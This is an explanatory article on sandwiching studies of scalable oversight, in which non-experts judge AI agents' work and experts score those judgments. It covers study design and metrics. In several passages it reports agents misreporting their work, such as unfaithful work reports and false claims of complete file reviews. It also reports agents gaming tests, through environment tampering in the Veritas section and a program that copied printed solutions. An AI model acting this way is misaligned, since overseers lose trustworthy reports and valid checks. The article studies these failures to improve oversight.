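# Sandwiching studies in which non-experts judge the work of AI agents

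## What is a sandwiching study of agent work?

A sandwiching study is an experiment in which non-experts supervise an AI model that is better than they are at some task, and experts then judge the result. It is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check on their own. The first such experiments dealt with single answers to exam-style questions. AI systems now also carry out long jobs by themselves, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the work.

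In a sandwiching study of agent work, non-experts judge work done by an AI agent, and experts, such as data scientists, later establish how often those judgments were correct. The non-experts are in a position like that of a marketing manager who asks an agent which customers a shop is about to lose. In about forty steps, the agent cleans the sales files, joins tables, trains a predictive model, draws charts and writes a two-page summary with a list of customers to call and a stated accuracy of 93%. The manager has to decide whether the analysis is sound. They know the customers well but have never built a predictive model and cannot read the code. They cannot redo the analysis, and reading all forty steps would take an afternoon and might not help.

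### Cotra's proposal

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) starts from the language model GPT-3, which had probably absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on a forum, but tended to write like a random internet user instead. The problem was how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on this problem while some humans could still outdo the models. The proposal was to take a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

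The task has to be what Cotra calls "fuzzy", meaning no simple automatic signal distinguishes good work from bad. The board game Go does not qualify, because its rules determine who won. Cotra's examples were short programming puzzles, long answers in economics or physics, and translation between English and French. In each, experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code, or who barely know French, then try to match that model's performance by some other process. Cotra guessed that they would need models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, a way to split the problem among many people, and better methods for separating their good judgments from their mistakes.

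Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental design with three roles:

- **The non-expert** understands what the task is for and wants it done well, but can neither do it nor reliably check it without help.
- **The model** has most of the skill the task requires, but nobody can count on it to use that skill as intended.
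- **The expert** can judge the work and makes an honest effort to do so. The expert's verdict is the reference against which the study scores everyone else.

The design depends on the non-experts getting no help from the experts, not even from texts the experts wrote beforehand. The experts come in only at the end of each round. The experiment imitates a future in which an AI system outperforms every specialist, so there is no specialist to ask. Testing a method that relies on expert hints reveals little about whether it would work in that situation. A commenter under Cotra's post insisted that data from experts must stay out of the training too, and Cotra agreed that the post should have stressed this more.

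The same commenter doubted that the problem has a good general solution. A business owner knows what a deal is meant to achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, yet the two together usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer, even though people have had centuries to fix this. The analogy is a fair warning for the marketing manager, but it doesn't show how much is lost on a particular task or how much of that loss a particular kind of help removes. An experiment can measure both. Bowman and colleagues ran a first trial on multiple-choice questions, in which people using a chat assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without it.

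### Agents, trajectories and two kinds of judgment

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many turns. It calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, changes its environment, and uses the results to choose its next step. Its trajectory is the full record of the run, including the instructions, the reasoning shown, the actions, the tool results and the final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a booking agent may finish by reporting that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

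A rater, meaning anyone who judges, scores or criticises the work in a study, can therefore give two kinds of judgment. An outcome judgment concerns the final result, such as whether these are the customers the shop is about to lose. A process judgment concerns individual steps, such as whether it was legitimate, at step six, to count everyone who had bought nothing for ninety days as lost.

Judgments of an agent's outcome and its process can disagree. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) took customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes and used a language model to check whether the agent had also followed the company's rules and reported its data truthfully. Between 27% and 78% of the successes concealed a violation, though that range depends on the model's reading of the rules. Violations also differ in how much they matter. *Willful Disobedience*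 (2026), for example, counts it as a violation when an agent writes to the user and calls a tool in the same message, which may not change the final database. Raters judging the process therefore need to know which faults count.

### What changes when a trajectory replaces a single answer

The manager's predicament is close to a real case. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals, including designers, product managers and data scientists, half an hour to build a model of employee attrition with a coding agent. The dataset had no column recording who had left the company. Without intervention, the agent would construct one from other columns and then predict it from those same columns. Because this is circular, the model's accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained the error,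 and only 15 included a trained model.

The steps after labelling (the evaluation, the ranking of causes and the accuracy figure) may be done competently but rest on worthless labels. A rater who examines the last ten steps closely can find nothing wrong with them. The participants were steering the agent rather than judging a finished run, and Ma and colleagues chose the task because it makes this mistake likely, so eleven in 20 is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong. The study does show how an early error can spread and lead to what looks like a good result.

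Other errors occur in parts of the work that the rater doesn't look at. One task that *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set for regular users of AI agents required the agent to classify customer reviews and add only the new ones to a spreadsheet. The agent added all of them. Even if every classification was correct, the spreadsheet would contain duplicates, which a rater who checked only the classifications would miss. This problem doesn't arise when a model gives a single answer, because the text on the screen is all the model did.

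The agent also gives its own account of its work, which is often the only part anyone reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a developer whose program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because a routine was discarding every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. Of 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled from real coding sessions, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim, including claims that were false and claims that went further than the records support.

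Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found worse results on a narrower question. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked the tool records to see what each agent had opened. Even under a lenient standard, where a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. A rater needs the trajectory to catch these false or incomplete reports, because it requires comparing the report with the file reads.

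Seeing the trajectory creates its own difficulty, because a step that looks odd may not be a mistake. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) includes a web agent that had to put two products in a shopping cart and then remove one. The reference route takes 9 actions. The agent took 13, typed garbled searches and went back to the home page, but finished the job correctly. Anthropic warns test designers against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw, and recommends grading what the agent produced. That advice is sensible when there is a dependable way to check the result, but the manager has none, and the path is most of the available evidence. An inexperienced rater may well object to a harmless detour and miss an earlier choice that made the task fail.

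Judging an agent's work takes time. Bowman and colleagues estimate that reading a 5,000-word story takes 15 to 30 minutes, and a forty-step trajectory with code, tables and error messages is slower to read than a story. Anthropic describes reading transcripts as slow, hard to scale and liable to cause reviewer fatigue. This affects what researchers choose to study. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether non-experts could direct the building of a website, but they judged a written requirements document, largely because reviewing a whole codebase is expensive and demands expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that poor oversight can reinforce itself if the resulting feedback is used in training.

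### Three kinds of weak rater

Raters can fail at this for quite different reasons, and studies do not always keep them apart.

Some judges lack the relevant knowledge. Even with step six open on the screen and the whole afternoon free, the manager might still not see that a label built from the predictors makes the accuracy figure worthless. Such a judge is a non-expert in the strict sense, and is the kind of person Cotra had in mind.

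Some judges lack time. A data scientist with ten minutes would recognise the flaw if they reached it, but they may not get that far. A commenter under Cotra's post pointed out that researchers can create this weakness by limiting capable people's time. Bowman and colleagues did this in one of their two tasks, giving participants five minutes to answer questions about the 5,000-word story.

Other judges cannot see everything the agent did. Even with unlimited time, the data scientist may be unable to find the flaw from the two-page summary alone. This limit depends more on the interface than on the person, and it is common outside the laboratory, where many users see only a closing message and a finished file.

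A remedy for one weakness may not help with another. A good digest of the trajectory could help the hurried data scientist, who would see the problem in the line "constructed the label from purchase history", but the manager would read the same line without noticing it. Access to the full record helps a rater who lacked it but may overwhelm one who is short of time. So a study that weakens its raters by hurrying them gives limited evidence about people who do not understand the work, even if both groups start from the same accuracy. Real users often have more than one of these problems. Zhou and colleagues similarly trace the weakness of human supervisors to limited time and effort as well as missing expertise.

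### Evidence from partial studies

In a full sandwiching study of agent work, people who are not experts at the task judge an agent's trajectory with AI help, and researchers score their judgments against an expert verdict or an equally reliable test. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to meet all of these conditions.

Zhou and colleagues come closest in design because they explicitly adopt the three roles. But a language model played the non-expert in most of their experiments, another model did most of the grading, and the requirements document comes before any agent work on the website. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills check an agent's code, which sometimes contained a planted defect. The table compares these with the other studies described so far.

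| Study | Human non-experts | Agent trajectory | AI help with judging | Reference verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes, short of knowledge or of time | No, multiple-choice answers | Yes, a chat assistant | Answer keys |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly simulated | No, a requirements document | Yes, guided questions | Mostly a model grading against a list of requirements |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Partly, from beginners to advanced programmers | Partly, short coding tasks | Only the coding agent itself | Planted defects |
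| Ma and colleagues | Partly, mixed data-science skill | Partly, participants steered the run | Only the working agent itself | Notebooks scored for validity |
| Wu and colleagues | Not selected as such, regular agent users | Yes, completed runs | Partly, a model-generated workflow diagram | Errors identified beforehand |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people verified the work of a computer-operating agent using different displays of its actions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), human judges had AI help, but they judged answers from a GPT-4 model rather than agent work.

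The missing conditions probably make non-experts look better than they are. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants with more Python skill fixed more of the hidden defects, so a success rate among programmers likely overstates what the marketing manager would achieve. Raters in studies of single answers don't have to read through long work or find an early error buried in it, and simulated users don't get tired. However, a volunteer in a laboratory has little to lose by approving bad work, so a manager about to spend a budget on it might check more carefully.

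## How is such a study set up and scored?

Suppose a research team wants to know whether marketing managers can judge an AI agent's customer analyses, and whether they judge them better with help from a second AI model. The team has to choose tasks, collect agent runs, divide the managers into groups, decide what the managers see and what they submit, and compare their answers with expert verdicts.

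In the full design, the non-experts judge the model's work and keep steering or training the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. Bowman and colleagues left out the training in their trial. Zhou and colleagues stayed closer to the original idea by having a non-expert guide the model as it wrote a document, then scoring the document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met. Scoring raters' verdicts on finished runs takes less work and shows which mistakes they miss, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on those verdicts would improve.

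### Choosing tasks and trajectories

The task has to be one that experts can judge reliably and non-experts cannot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied both requirements to questions about science-fiction stories. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did. The judges never saw the stories, and in the main condition they based their decisions on a debate between two AI models that argued for different answers.

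A team studying customer analyses could filter its runs in the same way, using several data scientists and a few managers who take no further part in the study. It should then measure the gap between experts and non-experts again with new raters, because the first managers will fail on some runs by bad luck, and selecting those runs makes the task look harder than it is. Getting a trustworthy verdict from the data scientists is a separate problem.

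Agent tasks often have more than one defensible answer. One task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted three different calculations. Unless the task description specifies such details, a study will count a difference of opinion as a rater's mistake. *HANSEL* (2026), in which 14 people checked the answers of web agents, excluded open-ended tasks for this reason. Excluding them makes scoring less ambiguous but removes much of the fuzzy work that Cotra wanted to study.

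The trajectories can be real runs, as in both of those studies, or runs with planted defects, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Planting defects gives researchers more control, because they know exactly where the fault is and can vary how visible it is. Real runs contain the mistakes that agents actually make, so they are better for learning how managers would fare with an agent they might use.

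The team also has to decide how many runs should be flawed. In *HANSEL*, four of the eight agent answers were wrong. An even split lets the team measure equally well how often raters accept bad work and how often they reject good work. However, it also gives raters more reason to be suspicious than people have when their agent usually works. In *Confirmation bias*, the researchers told participants that the model was usually right and kept its actual record of 75% correct answers, so only 12 of the 48 questions could show whether anyone caught an error.

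### Dividing the raters into arms

The study compares results from four arms, which are groups or conditions. In the unassisted arm, managers judge the trajectories without AI help. In the assisted arm, managers judge with the help being tested. In the AI-alone arm, the assistant judges with no person involved. In the expert arm, data scientists judge the same trajectories.

The AI-alone arm should be as strong as the team can make it. Bowman and colleagues ran their model alone in several ways, and on exam questions it scored 57.2% when they simply asked and 65.6% when they gave it solved examples and took the best of 20 written-out attempts. People using the model scored 75.4%, so adding a person raised the score by about 18 points over the first result and 10 over the second.

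The experts in the expert arm should not be the people who set the reference verdicts, or they will score 100% by definition. A panel of data scientists might set the verdicts, while other data scientists judge the runs individually. Bowman and colleagues had no expert arm and used published estimates of expert performance instead. *HANSEL* and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* each compare one display of the agent's work with another and have neither an expert nor an AI-alone arm. They can show which display worked better, but not how close it brought people to expert performance.

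### What raters see and what they return

Every participant should get the same task description and trajectory, and the team has to decide which other tools to allow. In the final study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. The researchers suspect that this reduced the difference in results between the two displays. It also means that these participants lacked time or patience rather than knowledge. In *Confirmation bias*, participants could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online but could not use other AI systems.

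The simplest response is to accept or reject the run, which is also the decision the manager faces. A third option complicates scoring unless the team plans for it. One study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* let raters answer that they had insufficient information. During the study, the researchers realised that this was a reasonable answer for several tasks, and one researcher had to decide which tasks those were before the analysis.

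Some studies ask for a correction instead. In *HANSEL*, participants submitted the answer they believed was right, whether or not it was the agent's. This doesn't separate noticing an error from being able to fix it. In the aquarium task, the agent often estimated a youth price that it could not find. Three of the six people affected noticed, but none of the three got the right total. Scoring only their final answers would group them with the three who didn't notice.

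Other formats suit other purposes, especially if the team wants to use the feedback for training:

- A preference between two trajectories. The score is how often the rater picks the run that experts prefer, and guessing gives 50%. Two bad runs still produce a winner, so a preference doesn't establish that either is good enough to use.
- The faulty step. In a forty-step run with one fault, a random guess is right once in forty. The team needs a rule for runs with several errors, such as counting the earliest one that the agent never repaired.
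- A written critique. An expert has to read each critique and decide whether the flaw is real and important. This is slow, but it exposes a rater who rejects a bad run for a mistaken reason, which would count as a correct verdict under accept or reject.
- A numerical reward, such as a mark from 0 to 10. Raters use such scales differently, so a fair score is how often a rater gives a correct run a higher mark than a flawed one.

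Formats that concern individual steps need extra care because the reference is less certain. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automatic checker agreed with human labels less often about process than about outcome in all three settings tested, even after allowing for chance agreement. The paper's explanation is that judging process is more subjective. Although this result compares a machine with people, it suggests that a team should check how well its experts agree about steps before marking managers wrong for disagreeing with them.

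### Who judges which run

In a between-subject design, each rater works in only one arm. In a within-subject design, each rater works in several, so differences in skill between raters largely cancel out when the arms are compared.

The choice affects how many people a study needs. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* was between-subject, with half of the participants receiving AI-written research guidance and half receiving none. The researchers estimated by simulation that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions. *HANSEL* was within-subject and used 14 people. The researchers paired the eight tasks by type, such as two price calculations, and each person did one task from each pair with the new display and the other with an ordinary one. Half of the people began with the new display and half with the ordinary one,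 so each task was done with both displays, but by different people.

Within-subject designs have the weakness that people carry what they learn in one arm into the next. A manager whose assistant has repeatedly pointed out circular labels will start looking for them unprompted. If that manager then moves to the unassisted arm, the assistance will seem to have helped less than it did. Bowman and colleagues knowingly accepted this risk by putting the assisted questions first, so that learning could only shrink the measured benefit. Separate groups are safer when the assistance is likely to teach people something.

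The order of the runs can also matter. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, and having seen a failure at any earlier point made no overall difference. Still, giving every rater the same sequence, as *HANSEL* did, would be unwise.

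No rater should see the same task twice, even in different arms. People remember the flaw they found, and even if the agent does the task again, they already know what the right answer looks like. Khan and colleagues could reuse questions with AI judges, which keep no memory between experiments. For human judges, they ruled out repeated questions and second questions about the same story, which left 200 usable questions. In a study of agents, a dataset, website or codebase corresponds to the story, so ten analyses of one shop's sales files have to go to ten different managers.

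Telling raters how they did creates a similar problem. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the number of silent defects resolved rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Practice, feedback or both could explain the rise. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, which is closer to the situation of a manager who may not learn for months that an analysis was wrong.

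### Scoring the verdicts

In a hypothetical study of 100 trajectories, 70 are correct and 30 are flawed. Each arm produces one verdict per trajectory. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed trajectories that raters accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct trajectories that they reject.

| | Correct runs accepted, of 70 | Flawed runs rejected, of 30 | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
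|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 70 | 0 | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Unassisted raters | 60 | 10 | 70% | 67% | 14% |
| Assisted raters | 65 | 15 | 80% | 50% | 7% |
| Experts | 67 | 27 | 94% | 10% | 4% |

The unassisted raters are no more accurate than someone who accepts every run, because they reject one good run for each flawed run they catch. Their approval is still slightly informative, since 25% of the runs they accept are flawed (20 of 80), compared with 30% of all runs.

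The gap recovered expresses how far assistance brings non-experts towards expert performance:

gap recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

The gap recovered here is (80 − 70) / (94 − 70) = 10/24, or 42%, even though half of the flawed work still passes. Five of the ten additional correct verdicts are flaws caught, and the other five are good runs that raters no longer reject. For flawed runs alone, the gap recovered is (15 − 10) / (27 − 10), or 29%. This figure is more useful if the manager is worried about bad work.

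The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their formula as (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak). The score is 0 when the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 when it matches a strong model trained on true labels. With human raters, the formula is the same, except that the ceiling is the accuracy of experts.

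That ceiling can change the result a great deal. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help and 88% after reading a debate. In published results, readers who have the story score 89%, so the debate recovered 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues expect 89% to be too low for their filtered questions, and if readers with the story would get all of them right, the debate recovered only 70%.

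The gap recovered also depends on the mix of good and bad runs. Suppose the raters in the invented study behave as before, but 90 of the 100 runs are correct. The gap recovered rises from 42% to 55%, yet the assisted raters' accuracy is about 89%, slightly below the 90% they would get by accepting every run. With an even split, the gap recovered would be 36%. A study should therefore always report false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, so that readers can work out how the same raters would score on an agent that fails more or less often.

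The deference baseline is the accuracy a rater would get by always accepting the AI's output. If the only AI output is the agent's work, this means accepting every run, which scores 70% in the original example. If an assistant also recommends a verdict, following the assistant is a further baseline, measured in the AI-alone arm. If the invented assistant were right about 85 of the 100 runs by itself, the managers, who scored 80%, would have done better to copy it. In *Confirmation bias*, the model's answers were right 75% of the time and the two groups of participants reached 73% and 74%, so their research made them no more accurate than copying the model would have.

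Calibration is the match between how sure raters are and how often they are right. Verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. Bowman and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences. Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true answer, coded as 1 or 0. Confident mistakes get a much larger penalty under this score. Being 95% sure of a wrong answer adds a penalty of 0.90, while being 55% sure of it adds 0.30. Both methods need probabilities. The seven-point ratings in *HANSEL* can show that confidence went up, but not whether it was calibrated, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a specific probability of being right.

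Good calibration would let the manager pass doubtful cases to a data scientist. When Khan and colleagues set aside debate judgments below 75% confidence, accuracy on the remaining 65% of questions was 94%. Using confidence to pick out doubtful cases would have worked badly for the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect.

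### How much information the verdicts contain

Twenty managers who each judge ten trajectories return 200 verdicts, but a careless manager is careless ten times, so these verdicts contain less information than 200 from different people. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per rater, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdicts by the same rater, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 200 by 1.9 gives about 105 effective verdicts.

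Asking the same people for more verdicts soon stops helping. If the twenty managers gave 100 verdicts each, their 2,000 verdicts would be worth about 183 independent ones, and however many more they gave, the total would never be worth more than 200 independent verdicts. A person can also judge only a limited number of runs attentively in one session.

The correction can be large enough to change a conclusion. Suppose ten managers in each arm of the invented study judged ten runs apiece, which covers all 100 trajectories. Each arm then has about 53 effective verdicts, and the assisted arm's ten-point advantage has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so the true benefit could be zero even though the gap recovered was 42%.

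Trajectories also differ in difficulty, often by more than raters differ in skill. In *Confirmation bias*, the spread between questions was about three times the spread between participants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the programming task. If all twenty managers judge the same ten runs, the result depends heavily on which ten the team chose, and recruiting more managers does not reduce that dependence.

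Researchers deal with both kinds of variation in a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of assistance alongside an adjustment for each rater and each trajectory:

log odds of a correct verdict = baseline + effect of assistance + rater's deviation + trajectory's deviation

Log odds express a probability on a scale where the model's terms can be added. The model treats the raters and trajectories as samples from larger populations, so its margin of error covers raters and trajectories that the study never included. *Confirmation bias* treated participants and questions this way. *HANSEL* did so for participants but treated its eight tasks as fixed, which supports conclusions about those tasks but not about web tasks in general. *HANSEL* also had few cases in which the agent was wrong. In those cases, people submitted the right answer 19 of 28 times (68%) with the new display and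 17 of 28 times (61%) with the ordinary one.

### Checking that the study tests oversight

The unassisted raters must do clearly worse than the experts, or assistance has no gap to close. If the gap is small, the fraction of the gap recovered is also unstable. For example, if unassisted managers scored 90% and experts 94%, a change of two verdicts in a hundred with assistance would move that fraction by 50 percentage points.

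Bowman and colleagues ran into this problem with individual raters. On each of their two tasks, one of the five people scored far higher without help than the others did (84% against 57% on exam questions, and 89% against 49% on timed reading). They excluded both people because neither was a non-expert in the required sense. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. Screening people on separate tasks before the study would avoid choosing raters by their results.

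The flawed work must also be convincing enough to fool some unassisted raters, because otherwise a high score is little evidence that the oversight method works. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had judges question a consultant who argued for one answer, which might be wrong. The judges were right 80% of the time with AI consultants and 74% with human ones. The difference may be due to chance, but the paper's explanation is partly that the AI models argued much less convincingly for wrong answers, whereas dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which gives the judge the right answer. Rewording a small part of one prompt caused concessions on another 3% of their questions.

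The flaws in agent runs can also be too obvious. If the analysis ends in an error message, or the agent reports that it could not open the sales files, any manager will reject it. A flawed set full of such runs would produce a low false acceptance rate but no evidence about circular labels. In the invented study, unassisted raters accept 20 of the 30 flawed runs, so the flaws are hard enough to spot. If a flaw is too well hidden, the experts who set the reference may miss it too and label the run correct. A manager who rejects that run for a good reason then loses a point.

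## Where do the expert verdicts come from?

The team studying customer analyses needs a correct verdict on each run before it can score the raters. It can ask a panel of data scientists, use an automatic test, or plant the errors itself so that it knows where they are. Any of these methods can produce a wrong verdict, and the team will then penalise raters who were right.

### Expert panels

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models judge agents that operate computers, using a panel's verdicts as the reference. No non-experts took part, but a sandwiching study needs the same kind of reference. Three annotators independently read each of 1,128 trajectories, including every screenshot, and gave a verdict of success or failure with their reasons. If all three agreed, the verdict was final. They split on 282 trajectories, a quarter of the total, and two senior reviewers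 decided each of these together after discussion. This stage also removed 109 trajectories with quality problems, leaving 1,019.

Senior reviewers later re-examined 373 difficult trajectories to build a harder subset and found that 18, about 5%, had the wrong label. The other 646 had no second check, so they probably contain some errors too, though at a lower rate if those cases are easier. The annotators were computer science graduate students who had tried out the applications beforehand. They knew enough to judge whether an agent edited a file correctly, but a panel judging customer analyses would need people who have built predictive models.

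Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of the trajectories. Some of that is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797, but the standard formula gives a lower figure. With two possible verdicts, chance disagreement is at most 50%, so an observed disagreement of 16.7% limits alpha to about 0.67 at most.

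In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), the expert verdicts come from three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, who labelled AI critiques of agent work. AI judges had examined 225 customer-service and data-analysis trajectories step by step and written a critique wherever they flagged an error. The data scientists found 49% of the 1,131 critiques entirely correct. Another 26% pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 25% were false alarms. The best AI judge was right about the location of an error around 88% of the time and about the reason around 65% of the time.

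Agreement among the three annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.78. If their labels had the same mix as those in the full data set, any two of them agreed on roughly 86% of critiques. But alpha was calculated from only the 15 trajectories that all three labelled. They divided the rest among themselves, so most labels are one person's opinion, though a senior annotator made periodic checks.

The annotators also saw only trajectories in which an AI judge had already flagged something, and they labelled only the flagged steps. *Counsel* therefore measures false alarms much better than missed errors. This is a serious limit for a sandwiching study, because errors that nobody flags are the most likely to lead to a false acceptance. The annotators also read the AI's critique before deciding, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

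In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and collected 67,264 labels on individual steps. Trained annotators recorded which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. To keep the second opinion independent, a reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.99 for the subgoal served and 0.94 for completion, but 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last two are more subjective. For example, if a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug, reasonable judges could disagree about whether it made progress.

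Agreement this high shows that people can label long trajectories consistently when the questions are narrow, but none of these questions is about whether a step was sound. In the marketing manager's case, the step that counted everyone inactive for ninety days as lost would count as completing a subgoal such as "label the lost customers". A sandwiching study that scores process judgments needs experts to decide whether that step was sound, and they may agree less about that.

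The effect of a panel's mistakes depends on whether the raters share them. In the invented study of 100 runs, unassisted raters scored 70%, assisted raters 80% and experts 94%. If the panel got 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, those scores would fall to about 66%, 74% and 85%. Assistance would still close 42% of the gap between unassisted raters and experts, but its benefit would shrink from ten points to eight, so the team would need more raters to detect it.

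Mistakes that the panel and the raters share are harder to notice. Suppose five runs that the panel called correct contain a flaw so well hidden that everyone in every arm accepted them. The experts' actual false acceptance rate would then be 23% (8 of 35) instead of the reported 10%, and the assisted raters' would be 57% instead of 50%, but nothing in the study's results would reveal this.

### Automatic tests

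An automatic test is easy to repeat and isn't affected by fatigue, but it covers only what its designer thought to check. The 93% accuracy in the manager's summary came from an automatic test, which the agent passed by predicting a label it had built from the same data.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between passing a test and satisfying an expert. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes the tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches to three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They were skilled reviewers judging finished code, so the study is evidence about the expert verdicts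 used as a reference rather than about oversight by non-experts.

To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even on this adjusted scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

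The agents could not revise their patches after feedback, which human developers usually can, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents. But the study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of reference. A rater who approved every patch that passed the tests would be 100% accurate when scored against the tests, but at best about 50% accurate when scored against the maintainers' verdicts.

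The maintainers' verdicts are not necessarily the better reference. They rejected some patches because the code failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and others because the code was badly written. A user who only needs the bug fixed might reasonably accept badly written code. A study should therefore record the reason for each rejection, so that it can separately count the faults its raters were supposed to catch.

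Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. METR found this fault in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but its sample was small and not random. OpenAI had audited the problems where wrongful rejections were most likely.

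OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five software engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks and formed their own view before reading an AI analysis. They judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to say that a test checked too little to catch incomplete work.

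An agent may pass a weak test without solving the task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any of the tasks, because the agent could tamper with the environment in which the tests ran. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a 134-line program got full marks on a test for a fluid simulation by evaluating the exact solutions printed in the task's specification, without simulating anything. The researchers found 28 defects in their tests and related materials, and in all but one case they had first blamed the model. They recommend suspecting the test when several separately generated programs produce the same result and it differs from the test's.

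### Planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues damaged correct work by removing an agent's last change to a database, deleting one line from a patch, cutting a script short or corrupting an output file.

Damaged work can still be correct, for example if the deleted line was redundant. Undamaged runs need checking too, because the agent may have made its own mistake. Zhang and colleagues settled cases by hand whenever a benchmark's official test disagreed with the intended label.

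It is also hard to plant an error in a long trajectory. If researchers rewrite step six of a finished run to include an error, the tables and charts in later steps will still show the results of the original step. A rater could notice the mismatch without understanding what is wrong with the new step. Restarting the agent from the altered step avoids this, but the agent may then find and fix the error.

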